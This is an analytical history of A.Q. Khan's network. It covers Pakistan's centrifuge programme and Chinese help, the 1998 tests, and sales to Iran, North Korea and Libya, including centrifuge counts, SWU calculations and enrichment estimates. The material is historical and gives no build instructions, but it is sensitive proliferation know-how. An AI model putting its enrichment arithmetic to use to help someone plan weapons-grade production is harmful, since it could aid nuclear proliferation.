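| Weapon ready to test at a week's notice | 10 December 1984 | |
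| Nuclear tests | | 28 and 30 May 1998 |

The sources also disagree about where the first enrichment took place. The Carnegie chronology places it at Kahuta, and the Wisconsin Project places it at Rawalpindi. Rawalpindi seems more likely, because Khan's article describes a pilot plant that was running or nearly running while the main plant was still being planned.

The two dates Khan gave for weapons-grade uranium are only months apart, and both could be right, since a laboratory could begin making it in late 1982 and reach 90% enrichment early the next year. Some Pakistani accounts are harder to explain because they put the first highly enriched uranium as late as 1985. That date may mark when Kahuta could produce it steadily, whereas Khan had good reason to count from the first successful sample.

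Khan's claim that his laboratory had a weapon ready in December 1984 is physically possible. Enriching enough uranium for one weapon takes about 4,800 SWU, so a plant that started in early 1983 would have had to perform about 2,500 SWU a year. At 1–2 SWU per machine, that would have required 1,250 to 2,500 working centrifuges, and Kahuta had installed more than that by 1981. But even if the plant produced enough uranium, only Khan's word supports the claim that his laboratory had a working weapon.

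Earthquakes made it difficult to keep the centrifuges running. In September 1981 a magnitude 6.1 earthquake caused 4,000 of them to crash, according to *Eating Grass* as reviewed in Arms Control Today. At 1–2 SWU each, those machines could have produced roughly one or two bombs' worth of uranium a year. KRL's scientists and army engineers redesigned the beds on which the centrifuges stood. Another earthquake in 1983 destroyed hundreds of machines, far fewer than before. The new beds may have limited the damage, or the second shock may have been weaker at the site.

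Papers from Almelo were unlikely to help much with earthquakes, since the Netherlands has few serious ones. The staff at Kahuta had to learn how earthquakes affected centrifuges by losing machines, much as Iran's technicians later learned from failures to wear gloves.

The laboratory also ran short of uranium hexafluoride, which Khan's colleagues had trouble making. In the account Jha quotes, Khan said that a Chinese delivery of 15 tons made it possible to begin producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982. A centrifuge specialist from the Netherlands would not necessarily have known how to make the gas, because chemists make it in a separate plant.

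According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western intelligence agencies concluded before 1992 that Pakistan had built both the G-1 and G-2 centrifuges and could perform between 9,000 and 15,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. That is enough for two or three bombs a year. That capacity would have required at least 1,800 to 3,000 centrifuges, even if each performed about 5 SWU a year, the top of the agencies' range.

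### Buying the plant in Europe

The PAEC was buying centrifuge equipment before A.Q. Khan returned to Pakistan. Its chief purchasing officer in Europe, Shafique Ahmad Butt, worked from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels. In his book, Feroz Khan rates Butt at least as important as A.Q. Khan in the contest between Pakistan's buyers and Western export officials.

Khan contributed his knowledge of which companies made what. The Acronym Institute thinks his supplier list was perhaps more important than the stolen designs, and Khan stressed his "intimate knowledge" of European countries and their manufacturers. Fitzpatrick thinks Khan's most significant contribution was possibly his personal connections, some of them with people he had known for years. At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen eventually did business with him, and his buyers often offered up to 50% more than the market price.

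In the early years, Pakistan could buy large pieces of the plant ready-made. CORA Engineering, a Swiss firm, built a unit that turned uranium feed into gas for the centrifuges and back into a solid afterwards. MERIP reports that flying it to Pakistan took three C-130 military transport planes. The buyer of such a unit can leave many of the hardest engineering problems to the supplier.

Governments tightened their export controls in the late 1970s. According to Fitzpatrick, Pakistan responded by ordering components instead of complete units and building workshops to make as many parts as possible itself. Sometimes it ordered unfinished parts, which the controls did not necessarily cover. By 1981–82 its buyers were asking European companies for both metal components for nuclear weapons and the precision lathes used to make them.

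Export controls made equipment more expensive and probably slower to arrive, and some orders must have failed. But each refusal also gave Pakistan a reason to learn to make the item at home, and KRL's staff acquired manufacturing skills they would not have needed if European firms had kept selling complete units. Those skills later allowed KRL to supply other countries.

A.Q. Khan attributed the buyers' success to his side always being a step ahead. "They could not outmaneuver us," he said on television. Feroz Khan puts more weight on slow bureaucracies in the supplier countries and their failure to cooperate. Both explanations have some merit, but the second fits the Dutch record better. A.Q. Khan could write freely to former colleagues in the Netherlands for years after the authorities there had begun to suspect him, and some of those colleagues replied with help.

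### Uranium and a bomb design from China

Khan's connection with China began in September 1976, soon after he took over enrichment. He travelled with the Pakistani delegation to Mao Zedong's funeral and briefed senior Chinese nuclear officials on the stolen technology, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). The article calls the technology gaseous diffusion, but Khan had worked on centrifuges. In the trade that followed, Pakistan helped to build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China, and Khan wrote that it sent 135 C-130 loads of machines and instruments. Teams from each country spent weeks at a time in the other.

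Pakistan's gain from its dealings with China is clearer than China's, since China had been researching centrifuges since 1958. Khan's fullest accounts reached the *Washington Post* through Simon Henderson, a former journalist who had corresponded with him. Drawing on these accounts, Smith and Warrick report in *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes* that a Pakistani C-130 left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 carrying enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs and the blueprint of a simple weapon that China had already tested.

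Accounts of the transfer differ on its date and circumstances. *Chinese aid to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program* (2017), a blog post that quotes *Eating Grass*, dates it to 1981, identifies the weapon as the CHIC-4, and says Zia sent a general, Syed Zamin Naqvi, with Khan to ask for the material. In his own narrative, as quoted in The Hindu, Khan says that 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium was given "upon my personal request". Both accounts could describe the same visit, but Khan's characteristically omits the general.

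Khan was under house arrest when the *Post* published his story, and he had reason to describe a bargain between two governments, since it made him look less like a rogue dealer. Chinese officials have denied for decades that they helped any country to acquire nuclear weapons. But American officials told Smith and Warrick that they had known about the uranium transfer for many years and had once confronted the Chinese in private. The transfer of the design is well established, because the Chinese blueprint later turned up in Libya, where Khan's network had sold it. The transfer of uranium is likely, but the figure of 50 kg depends mostly on Khan.

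The gas may have been nearly as useful as the weapons-grade metal. A.Q. Khan listed 10 tons of natural uranium hexafluoride and 5 tons already enriched to 3% in a letter to his wife, which Feroz Khan treats as probably genuine but not certain. The total matches the 15 tons in the other account. A plant needs about 79 SWU to make each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from 3% material, compared with 193 from natural uranium, if it leaves 0.3% in the waste in both cases. The 5 tons of enriched gas contain about 3.4 tons of uranium, enough for roughly 100 kg of weapons-grade material, or four bombs. If A.Q. Khan's figures are right, China did well over half of the enrichment work for those bombs before the gas reached Kahuta.

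Chinese support continued after that. The Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* says observers saw Chinese scientists working at Kahuta in 1984, soon after China's premier told guests at a White House dinner that his country did not help others develop nuclear weapons. *Eating Grass* also lists 5,000 magnets of a type used in centrifuges as part of this support. Samar Mubarakmand, a senior PAEC scientist, told Feroz Khan that Chinese help with bomb design was "limited" and came only on request. He had an interest in saying so, because the PAEC's claim to credit for the bomb rests on having designed one.

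### The tests of 1998 and the dispute over credit

India tested three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998. Two days later Khan, of KRL, and Mubarakmand, of the PAEC, argued before Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, over which organisation should carry out Pakistan's own tests. Mubarakmand said that his team needed only ten days. Krepon, drawing on *Eating Grass*, thinks Khan could hardly have matched that. The next day a KRL official went to the PAEC and asked for two bombs, as though the government had already chosen KRL. Khan reportedly wrote to Sharif calling the PAEC's people "carpenters and blacksmiths".

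The army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, chose the PAEC to conduct the tests but let Khan and a few of his staff attend after Khan protested. According to Mubarakmand, Khan then wanted to push the button. The PAEC refused and gave the job to Muhammad Arshad, a junior colleague who had done the most to design the trigger. Feroz Khan writes that the PAEC used only two complete bombs in the tests of 28 and 30 May because it could not spare more. The other devices had working triggers but natural uranium in place of HEU.

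Many Pakistanis called A.Q. Khan the father of the bomb, and he said in a 2009 interview that "the credit goes to me and my team." The state encouraged this view by giving him its highest civilian honour in 1996 and again in 1999. Munir Khan received the same honour only in 2012, 13 years after his death.

The histories that dispute this are better researched than Khan's own accounts, but they are not neutral. Feroz Khan interviewed many of the officers and scientists involved but not A.Q. Khan. Ahmed had access to Munir Khan's personal papers, as a scholarly review of *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* notes. Noor, in *Pakistan's pathway to the bomb* (2023), singles out Ahmed's interview with Munir Khan as a new source. The books are not independent of each other either, since Ahmed helped with the research for Feroz Khan's *Eating Grass*, according to the political scientist Christopher Clary.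 More recently Farhatullah Babar, the PAEC's director of information in the 1970s, has written a book in Munir Khan's defence, which Dawn's *The Unsung Man Behind the Bomb* reviews.

Still, claims that Khan built the bomb are wrong, whichever memoirs one believes. The centrifuge project existed before he took charge of it, as his own letter shows. He never headed the whole nuclear programme, as the Nuclear Museum points out. In 1998 the army, which had dealt with both organisations for two decades, picked the PAEC to test the weapons.

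It is also an exaggeration to call A.Q. Khan mainly a showman. Pakistan's first weapons used enriched uranium, which KRL had learned to make, while Munir Khan's plutonium work mostly produced results later. A.Q. Khan supplied the designs that his engineers adapted, knew which companies to approach, and held together a laboratory that went from nothing to thousands of centrifuges in about five years. Alam and others did much of the science, and Butt made many of the early purchases. Hassan Abbas, whose book is reviewed in South Asian Voices' *Pakistan's Nuclear History*, calls Khan a catalyst for the programme but not the reason for it. That seems about right, provided one also recognises how much Pakistan itself contributed.

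### How much time Khan's material saved

In 1964, Union Carbide's engineers estimated that Pakistan would need nine years to succeed with foreign help and had no chance without it. The PAEC's project began in 1974, almost exactly nine years before the date Khan gave, early 1983. The match is probably partly luck, but it suggests that the engineers had a realistic idea of the work. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* treats Pakistan as an example of a less developed country that progressed faster with outside technology.

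Kemp's view that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge unaided suggests that Khan's effect was smaller. His evidence includes interviews with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan, according to MIT's *Scott Kemp on rethinking nuclear security efforts*. Without Khan, the PAEC's physicists could have started from Zippe's published report, but they would have had a less productive machine and more false starts.

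Khan's laboratory produced its first enriched uranium 20 months after its founding, then took nearly five years to reach weapons grade. His drawings would have shortened mainly the first stage. Alam's group, starting with Zippe's report and no one who had worked on a modern centrifuge, might have needed three to five years for that stage. The second stage involved mass production, repair and finding enough gas. The list of suppliers was more useful for this work than the drawings and might have saved another year. Together, these estimates suggest that Khan's material saved Pakistan roughly two to four years. This is a rough judgement, and anyone who doubts that the PAEC could have succeeded at all without Khan would put the figure higher.

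The estimate leaves out what Pakistan obtained by trading the centrifuge designs. In Feroz Khan's version of A.Q. Khan's account, KRL stored the Chinese uranium until 1985 and then offered to return it. China replied that Pakistan could keep it, in gratitude for help with centrifuges. If China gave its help partly in exchange for the designs, they brought Pakistan a tested weapon design and enough uranium for two bombs when Kahuta had produced little or no weapons-grade uranium. But China had its own reasons for wanting India's rival to have the bomb and might have helped anyway.

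## Sales to Iran and North Korea and the offer to Iraq, 1987–2002

By the mid-1980s KRL was replacing its P-1 centrifuges with the P-2, a faster machine that its engineers had adapted from the German G-2. According to Laufer, this left Khan with a surplus of P-1 parts, and he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's own plant needed. Western intelligence services, which had followed his purchases for years, apparently did not notice that he had started selling.

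Over roughly the next fifteen years, his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea and offered it, along with a bomb design, to Iraq. The Iranian sales are by far the best documented, because IAEA inspectors collected papers, took samples from the machines and interviewed people on both sides. A few government memos survive about the offer to Iraq. The evidence on North Korea is mostly testimony, much of it from people with a reason to slant their accounts.

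### What Iran bought in 1987

Before the 1979 revolution, Iran had nuclear contracts with Western companies and governments worth about $10 billion. The contracts lapsed, and when Iran tried to revive the programme in the mid-1980s, it found few countries willing to help. Iran told inspectors that it then decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007). The head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote to the prime minister for approval on 28 February 1987 and received it by 5 March.

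The offer survives as a single handwritten page, and twenty years later the IAEA had still not identified its author. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), the seller offered a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, workshop equipment, and the means to turn uranium gas back into metal and cast it. Laufer reports that such a package cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

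Iran says it took only drawings, specifications and some components from one or two dismantled machines, and bought some of the other equipment directly from other firms. The IAEA found this consistent with what it learned from members of the network.

Many of the papers dated from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, after Khan had left the Netherlands. They covered how to make and assemble the P-1, how it performed, and how to lay out cascades and a small plant. So Iran was probably buying a good deal of what KRL had learned at Kahuta, as well as what Khan had taken from URENCO.

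They included a 15-page document on converting uranium hexafluoride to metal and casting the metal into hemispheres. Hemispheres of HEU can form the core of a bomb and have no use in a power station. Iran said the network had included the document without being asked. That is believable, since the seller had offered casting equipment on its own list. Also, by 2007 the IAEA had seen no sign that Iran had carried out such work with uranium hexafluoride. But Iran had kept the document for 18 years before showing it to inspectors.

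It is less clear whether Iranians also received training. Laufer lists two suspected visits by Khan to the unfinished Iranian reactor at Bushehr, in 1986 and 1987, and an alleged agreement to train at least six Iranians at Pakistani nuclear institutes, some of them possibly at KRL. If any Iranians were trained, the benefit was hard to see. Iran told the IAEA that only three researchers worked on centrifuges between 1987 and 1993, and that it never asked the network for help then with the problems they ran into.

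### Parts, complaints and advice in the 1990s

The second sale began in 1993. Iran says the network approached an Iranian company unprompted, but members of the network remembered the events differently, and the IAEA could not confirm Iran's version. The deliveries are better established. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), Iran received parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges in two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996, with a second set of drawings that seems to have duplicated the first. Inspectors later concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods.

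B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who was Khan's chief lieutenant, told Malaysian police that Iran paid about $3 million in 1994 or 1995. Laufer wrote in 2005 that this payment was for P-2 parts. But in 2007 the IAEA reported that it had no credible evidence that Iran acquired P-2 machines or components in this period, so the payment was more likely for the P-1 shipments. If it covered all 500 machines, Iran paid about $6,000 for each.

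Many of the parts were poor. Iran complained, and at a meeting in Dubai in 1996 the network gave it a full set of general P-2 drawings as compensation. Iranian officials had earlier dated the handover to 1994 and then to 1995, but key members of the network confirmed the 1996 meeting. The P-2 was a better machine, but its drawings cost the network almost nothing to copy, whereas 500 sets of good parts would have been expensive.

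Iran also received some advice. It declared 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and said those from 1996 onwards covered the bad components and specific technical questions about running the P-1. These occasional conversations with intermediaries are the clearest case of the network passing practical knowledge to Iran. No source describes a centrifuge engineer from KRL working beside the Iranians for months, the way Zippe had worked with American engineers in Virginia.

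### From failed machines to Natanz

Iranian engineers first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999, twelve years after they received the drawings. Until then they had struggled to make reliable parts and to keep machines intact. By 2002 they were testing up to 19 machines with gas at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran.

The P-2 drawings were even less useful at first. Iranian officials told the IAEA that nobody worked on the design until 2002 because the country did not yet have the skill to make it. That year the AEOI hired a private contractor, who decided that Iran could not manufacture the P-2's steel rotor and designed a shorter one in a different material. He made and spun seven before his work ended in mid-2003.

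In 2004 the IAEA doubted that anyone could have done this so soon after first seeing the drawings, and suspected earlier work. By 2007, after examining the engineer's contract, logbooks and purchases, it had accepted that Iran's account of his work matched its own findings. If the account is true, a capable engineer made quick progress with drawings that had been useless to Iran in 1996. By then Iran had spent six more years learning to build the simpler machine.

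In 2001 Iran began building two enrichment plants at Natanz in central Iran, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002. After the IAEA enquired, Iran acknowledged the plants in February 2003 but said its work had started only in 1997 and had relied on published literature and computer modelling. IAEA centrifuge experts concluded that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that inspectors had recognised URENCO's designs when they visited (*Iran-Pakistan Atomic Link Seen*).

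Iran also tried to hide what it had done at Kalaye. It refused to let inspectors take samples there in March 2003, moved the equipment out, and renovated part of the building. It then admitted in August that it had obtained foreign drawings around 1987, and in October that it had tested machines with uranium.

Inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium (HEU) on centrifuge parts, although Iran said it had never enriched uranium above 1.2%. The imported parts carried traces of both low-enriched uranium and HEU, while Iranian-made parts showed mostly low-enriched uranium. This suggested that the network had sold Iran some parts already used in another country's enrichment programme, and the residue helped to expose the sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Is Aiding in Iran Inquiry* (2005) reported that Pakistani scientists flew components and uranium samples to Vienna in May 2005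 for comparison. The IAEA came to accept that contaminated equipment from Pakistan probably explained most of the particles.

Iran put gas into the first centrifuge at its pilot plant in June 2003 but stopped work that November during negotiations with European governments. It resumed in early 2006 and announced in April that a cascade of 164 centrifuges had produced uranium suitable for reactor fuel. By November 2007 inspectors had counted 18 such cascades, or 2,952 centrifuges, and confirmed that Iran had fed gas into all of them.

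At 1–2 SWU per machine, that plant could in theory have performed about 3,000 to 6,000 SWU a year, and one weapon needs roughly 4,800. But the operators were feeding it less gas than it was designed for, and the highest enrichment the IAEA had measured there was 4%.

### Iran's later machines and the loss of its plants

Iran calls its version of the P-1 the IR-1. Its engineers later built the IR-2m, based on the P-2, and then the IR-4 and IR-6, which no foreign supplier is known to have sold them. Iranian officials have claimed that the IR-6 does ten times the work of an IR-1, though outside estimates are lower. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60%.

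By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). With further enrichment, this would be enough for about ten weapons, at 25 kg of uranium each. Iran had already done about 99% of the separative work needed to reach 90%.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the campaign nine days later. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except possibly one. Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day but have still not seen it. In November 2026 the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in CNA's *IAEA increasingly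 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The inspectors never regained access to the bombed sites either. In September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) contains the text of the IAEA's latest report, which describes this history.

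A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. As of mid-November, no talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had begun since the war started, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026).

Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed much of the 60% uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency cannot verify this. It has not claimed that Iran has moved any of the uranium to a weapons programme, but it cannot rule this out. No one outside Iran can say how many centrifuges survive. Unlike in 1987, Iran now has people who have designed, built and run several generations of centrifuge, and it could rebuild a small plant without a foreign supplier of designs. Its speed would depend on which people,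 workshops and materials survive, and on whether its enemies noticed.

### The offer to Iraq, October 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and expected a war with the United States. On 6 October its intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, wrote to the country's secret nuclear weapons programme about a proposal from "the Pakistani scientist, Dr. 'Abd-el-Qadeer Khan" (translation, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1990). According to the letter, Khan was willing to supply bomb designs and help enrich uranium.

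There is no evidence that Khan met any Iraqis. The offer came through a middleman who met Mukhabarat officers at the offices of their purchasing company, according to Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB* ("A.B." stood for atomic bomb) identifies him as Malik Zahid, a Pakistani who claimed to work for a firm owned by Khan's brother.

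According to the sales pitch in the written offer, Pakistan had needed ten years and $300 million to get the bomb, but with Pakistan's experience and contacts Iraq could have one in about three years for $150 million. Rediff (2010) quotes these terms from a book by David Albright, a former weapons inspector. An earlier memo had mentioned an advance payment of $5 million for a weapon design.

The ten-year figure fits Khan's own dates for Pakistan's programme, 1974 to 1984. The promise of three years was much more doubtful. Iran had received its drawings three years before the offer to Iraq and did not put gas into a centrifuge until nine years after it.

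Laufer writes that Iraq is believed to have turned the offer down, suspecting a trap, but the Iraqi papers suggest that the country's scientists were interested. One official wrote in the margin that the Mukhabarat had given assurance that the offer was "not a sting operation", according to The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010). Another note proposed asking for a sample of the designs under the pretence that the intelligence service wanted it to check the sellers' abilities. The weapons programme's final instructions, which appear in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010), concentrated on bomb design, the help it needed most that autumn. German engineers were already helping it with centrifuges.

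No known document records a delivery or a payment, most likely because there was too little time before the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, about three months after the first memo. Inspectors obtained the papers in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected, but they could not determine whether the offer had come from Khan. Fitzpatrick thinks it was probably a private venture by the network but warns that the evidence is thin. Even so, a bomb design was apparently for sale in 1990, about a decade before the network delivered one to Libya.

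### North Korea and the missile trade

Khan's dealings with North Korea began with missile cooperation, which Pakistan started in 1992. KRL, which by then worked on missiles as well as enrichment, used North Korean help to develop the Ghauri, a version of the North Korean No Dong. Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times before 2004, according to Laufer, accompanied by military staff from KRL.

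Laufer dates the first suspected nuclear transfers to North Korea to around 1997 but calls the date highly uncertain. They may have continued until 2003, although the Pakistani government says they ended in 2001. Among the items transferred, he mentions old and discarded machines, drawings, technical data and some uranium hexafluoride. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that Khan sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges and some equipment, and that North Koreans received coaching, including visits to secret centrifuge plants.

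If Musharraf's account is right, North Korean engineers could examine complete machines and see how a working plant operated, which was help that Iran mostly lacked. Musharraf had a motive to blame Khan rather than the army, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much had left Pakistan while the army was watching.

American statements are vaguer. *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (Kerr, 2004) quotes President George W. Bush as saying in February 2004 that Khan and his associates had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with centrifuge designs and components and "in some cases, with complete centrifuges". Bush did not specify which country had received what.

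Whether Pakistan traded centrifuges for North Korean missiles is disputed. Pakistan was short of foreign currency in 1996, which would have made barter attractive, and visits between the two countries became more frequent afterwards. In the summer of 2001, American satellite images showed crews loading missile parts onto a Pakistani cargo plane outside Pyongyang. Intelligence services assumed that nuclear technology was going to North Korea, but according to Laufer they had no hard evidence. Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid for the missiles in cash and that the government had not agreed to any nuclear exchange. Khan claimed that the army chief, General Karamat, had known of such a deal, which Karamat denied.

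The timing and Khan's role in both trades make a link plausible, but they don't establish a formal barter agreement, since Khan could have used official missile trips to conduct his own separate business.

The sale had political effects long before any known North Korean plant was running. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea had frozen its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. American officials accused it of secret enrichment in October 2002, and the agreement collapsed. Fitzpatrick argues that Khan's transfers led to the collapse and to North Korea's return to plutonium, which it used in its first nuclear test in 2006. This assigns Khan much of the responsibility, although both governments had other complaints about the agreement and Washington chose how to respond. Still, it is fair to say that his centrifuges contributed indirectly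 to North Korea's plutonium bomb by helping to end the freeze.

### The plants North Korea built

In April 2003 German authorities stopped a ship carrying aluminium tubing to North Korea. The tubing seemed intended for the outer casings of P-2 centrifuges, which suggests that the country had chosen the P-2 and was preparing to make it in quantity. Outsiders saw the result in November 2010, when North Korean officials showed a new hall at their Yongbyon nuclear complex to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

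Hecker's hosts told him that the hall contained 2,000 centrifuges and could perform 8,000 SWU a year. They said that the machines were not P-1s and that North Korea had made them itself, modelling them on the centrifuges at Almelo and at Rokkasho in Japan. Hecker could not check the figures, which imply 4 SWU per machine a year, far more than a P-1 achieves but reasonable for a P-2. His hosts also said that construction had begun only in April 2009. Hecker thought this too fast for a first plant and inferred that North Korea had practised somewhere else.

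North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so everything known about its enrichment since then comes from satellite pictures, state media and intelligence. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said the North was operating four enrichment facilities every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names three suspected locations, Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, but Yongbyon now has more than one plant, so both counts can be right.

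Satellite images show that work on the second Yongbyon plant began in mid-December 2024 and that the exterior was largely finished by June 2025, according to CSIS (2026), a Washington research institute. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, visited the plant on 3 June 2026, and state media published photographs. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images and identified a two-storey building with room for up to 28 cascades, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026).

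The IAEA also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had started operating in January 2026, according to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026). By late October, builders had finished the outside of an extension to the hall Hecker had visited.

VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, estimates that the three main plants have a combined capacity of 90,900 SWU a year, about eleven times the capacity claimed in 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's estimate of annual output as 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 15 weapons at 25 kg each. Dividing the capacity by 193 SWU per kilogram gives about 470 kg, so VERTIC presumably assumes that some machines are idle or that less uranium-235 is left in the waste.

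Both numbers depend on guesses about how many centrifuges the buildings contain and how good they are. North Korean media suggested that the new plant enriches uranium more efficiently than the older ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). If so, the estimate may be too low.

### How long the buyers took

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea worked from the same family of designs but took very different lengths of time to install thousands of centrifuges.

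| | Pakistan | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First designs or machines from abroad | December 1975 | 1987 | About 1997, uncertain |
| First known use of uranium gas in a centrifuge | April 1978 | 1999 | Unknown |
| First known plant with thousands of machines | More than 4,000 by September 1981 | 2,952 in November 2007 | 2,000 in November 2010 |
| Time from first transfer to that plant | Under 6 years | About 20 years | About 13 years at most, if transfers began in 1997 |

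Iran's twenty years are a poor measure of how little drawings are worth without tacit knowledge, though they are sometimes used as one. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, had three people on the project for its first six years, and stopped work for more than two years during negotiations. A fairer starting date is 1997, when by its own account it began to commit more people. Iran then took ten years to get to the Natanz plant, or about eight without the suspension. That is still longer than Pakistan needed, even though Iran had drawings that KRL had corrected through experience, while Pakistan's engineers had started from Khan's incomplete set.

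Pakistan's advantages were a large, well-funded laboratory and European firms that could still sell it good components. Iran received parts that others had worn out or rejected, and some of its delay probably came from trying to make them work.

The IAEA's experts were surely right that Iran could not have developed its 2003 centrifuge from published sources alone, but Iran might still have built a centrifuge without Khan. If Kemp is right, a serious Iranian project begun in 1985 without foreign designs might have had a cruder plant by 2003 or even sooner. But Iran did not run a serious project in those years, and the drawings may have kept a small one going until the government was ready to pay for more. The network's sale probably saved Iran several years of design work and gave it a route to the better machines that followed.

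North Korea's shorter time fits the idea that complete centrifuges and coaching help a buyer more than drawings and loose parts. One case with an uncertain starting date can't prove this, and North Korea also had engineers with long experience of making missiles and running a plutonium programme under isolation. They started with about two dozen sample machines, if Musharraf's count is right, and built a plant with 2,000, then several larger plants. Iran's engineers started with parts for 500 machines, got nearly 3,000 working, and then moved on to models that Khan had never sold.

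## The order for a complete plant for Libya, 1997–2003

Iran and North Korea bought designs, machines and parts from the Khan network and then spent years learning to make centrifuges. Libya had little industry to build on, so it tried to buy a finished plant. It ordered 10,000 centrifuges, the equipment to feed and connect them, a workshop to make replacements, and uranium gas. The network also sent Libya a bomb design.

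The IAEA investigated the deal for more than four years after Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. Its final report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), calls Libya's description of the large order "consistent" with the agency's findings. It calls most of what Libya said about the earlier history only "not inconsistent", meaning that too little evidence survives to confirm it.

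### Why Libya bought instead of building

In the early 1980s Libya hired a foreign expert to help its technicians develop a centrifuge. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004) describes him as a European with relevant experience. He stayed for about ten years, until 1992, but according to Libya they never got a machine to work, whereas Zippe needed only two years in Virginia. The expert may have known less than Zippe, or he may have had too few skilled people and good workshops around him.

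In January 1984, three years before the network's first sale to Iran, Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell him centrifuge technology. The official declined because he thought Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya left this meeting out of its first declaration to the IAEA and gave details only after members of the network told inspectors in 2007 about early contacts.

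Talks resumed in 1989. In January 1991 Libya received some P-1 documents and components but no complete machine, and its officials decided they had overpaid. The United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Some of it later went to Iran.

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive the programme. Between 1994 and 1998 it founded institutes for casting, welding and technical training. Inspectors later found the institutes more capable than the universities they visited, where only one chemistry laboratory would have been useful to a weapons programme. Libyan officials said the institutes had no connection with the nuclear work, although the workshop intended for making centrifuges shared a site with one of them.

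### What Libya ordered

In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. At least one of the casings had been used in Pakistan until 1987. In September 2000 the network sent two P-2 machines as samples, and one was unfit for use with uranium gas, according to a report by the Institute for Science and International Security that Dawn summarised. Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later doubled the order. The IAEA's figure of 10,000 centrifuges is more reliable than the 6,000 given for the plant in a Carnegie Endowment (2010) summary of a talk by David Albright, because the agency checked Libya's account against shipping and payment records.

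Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), estimate that each of the plant's 10,000 machines had about 100 different components, so the network had to find about a million parts. They think the plant could have made enough HEU for roughly ten weapons a year. That is about right if each P-2 performed 4–5 SWU a year, since the plant would then produce 40,000 to 50,000 SWU a year and one weapon takes about 4,800.

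The price of the deal is often given as about $100 million. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's 2008 report contains no total. If the $100 million figure is right, Libya agreed to pay about $10,000 per centrifuge, including everything else in the order, while Iran seems to have paid roughly $6,000 for each set of P-1 parts.

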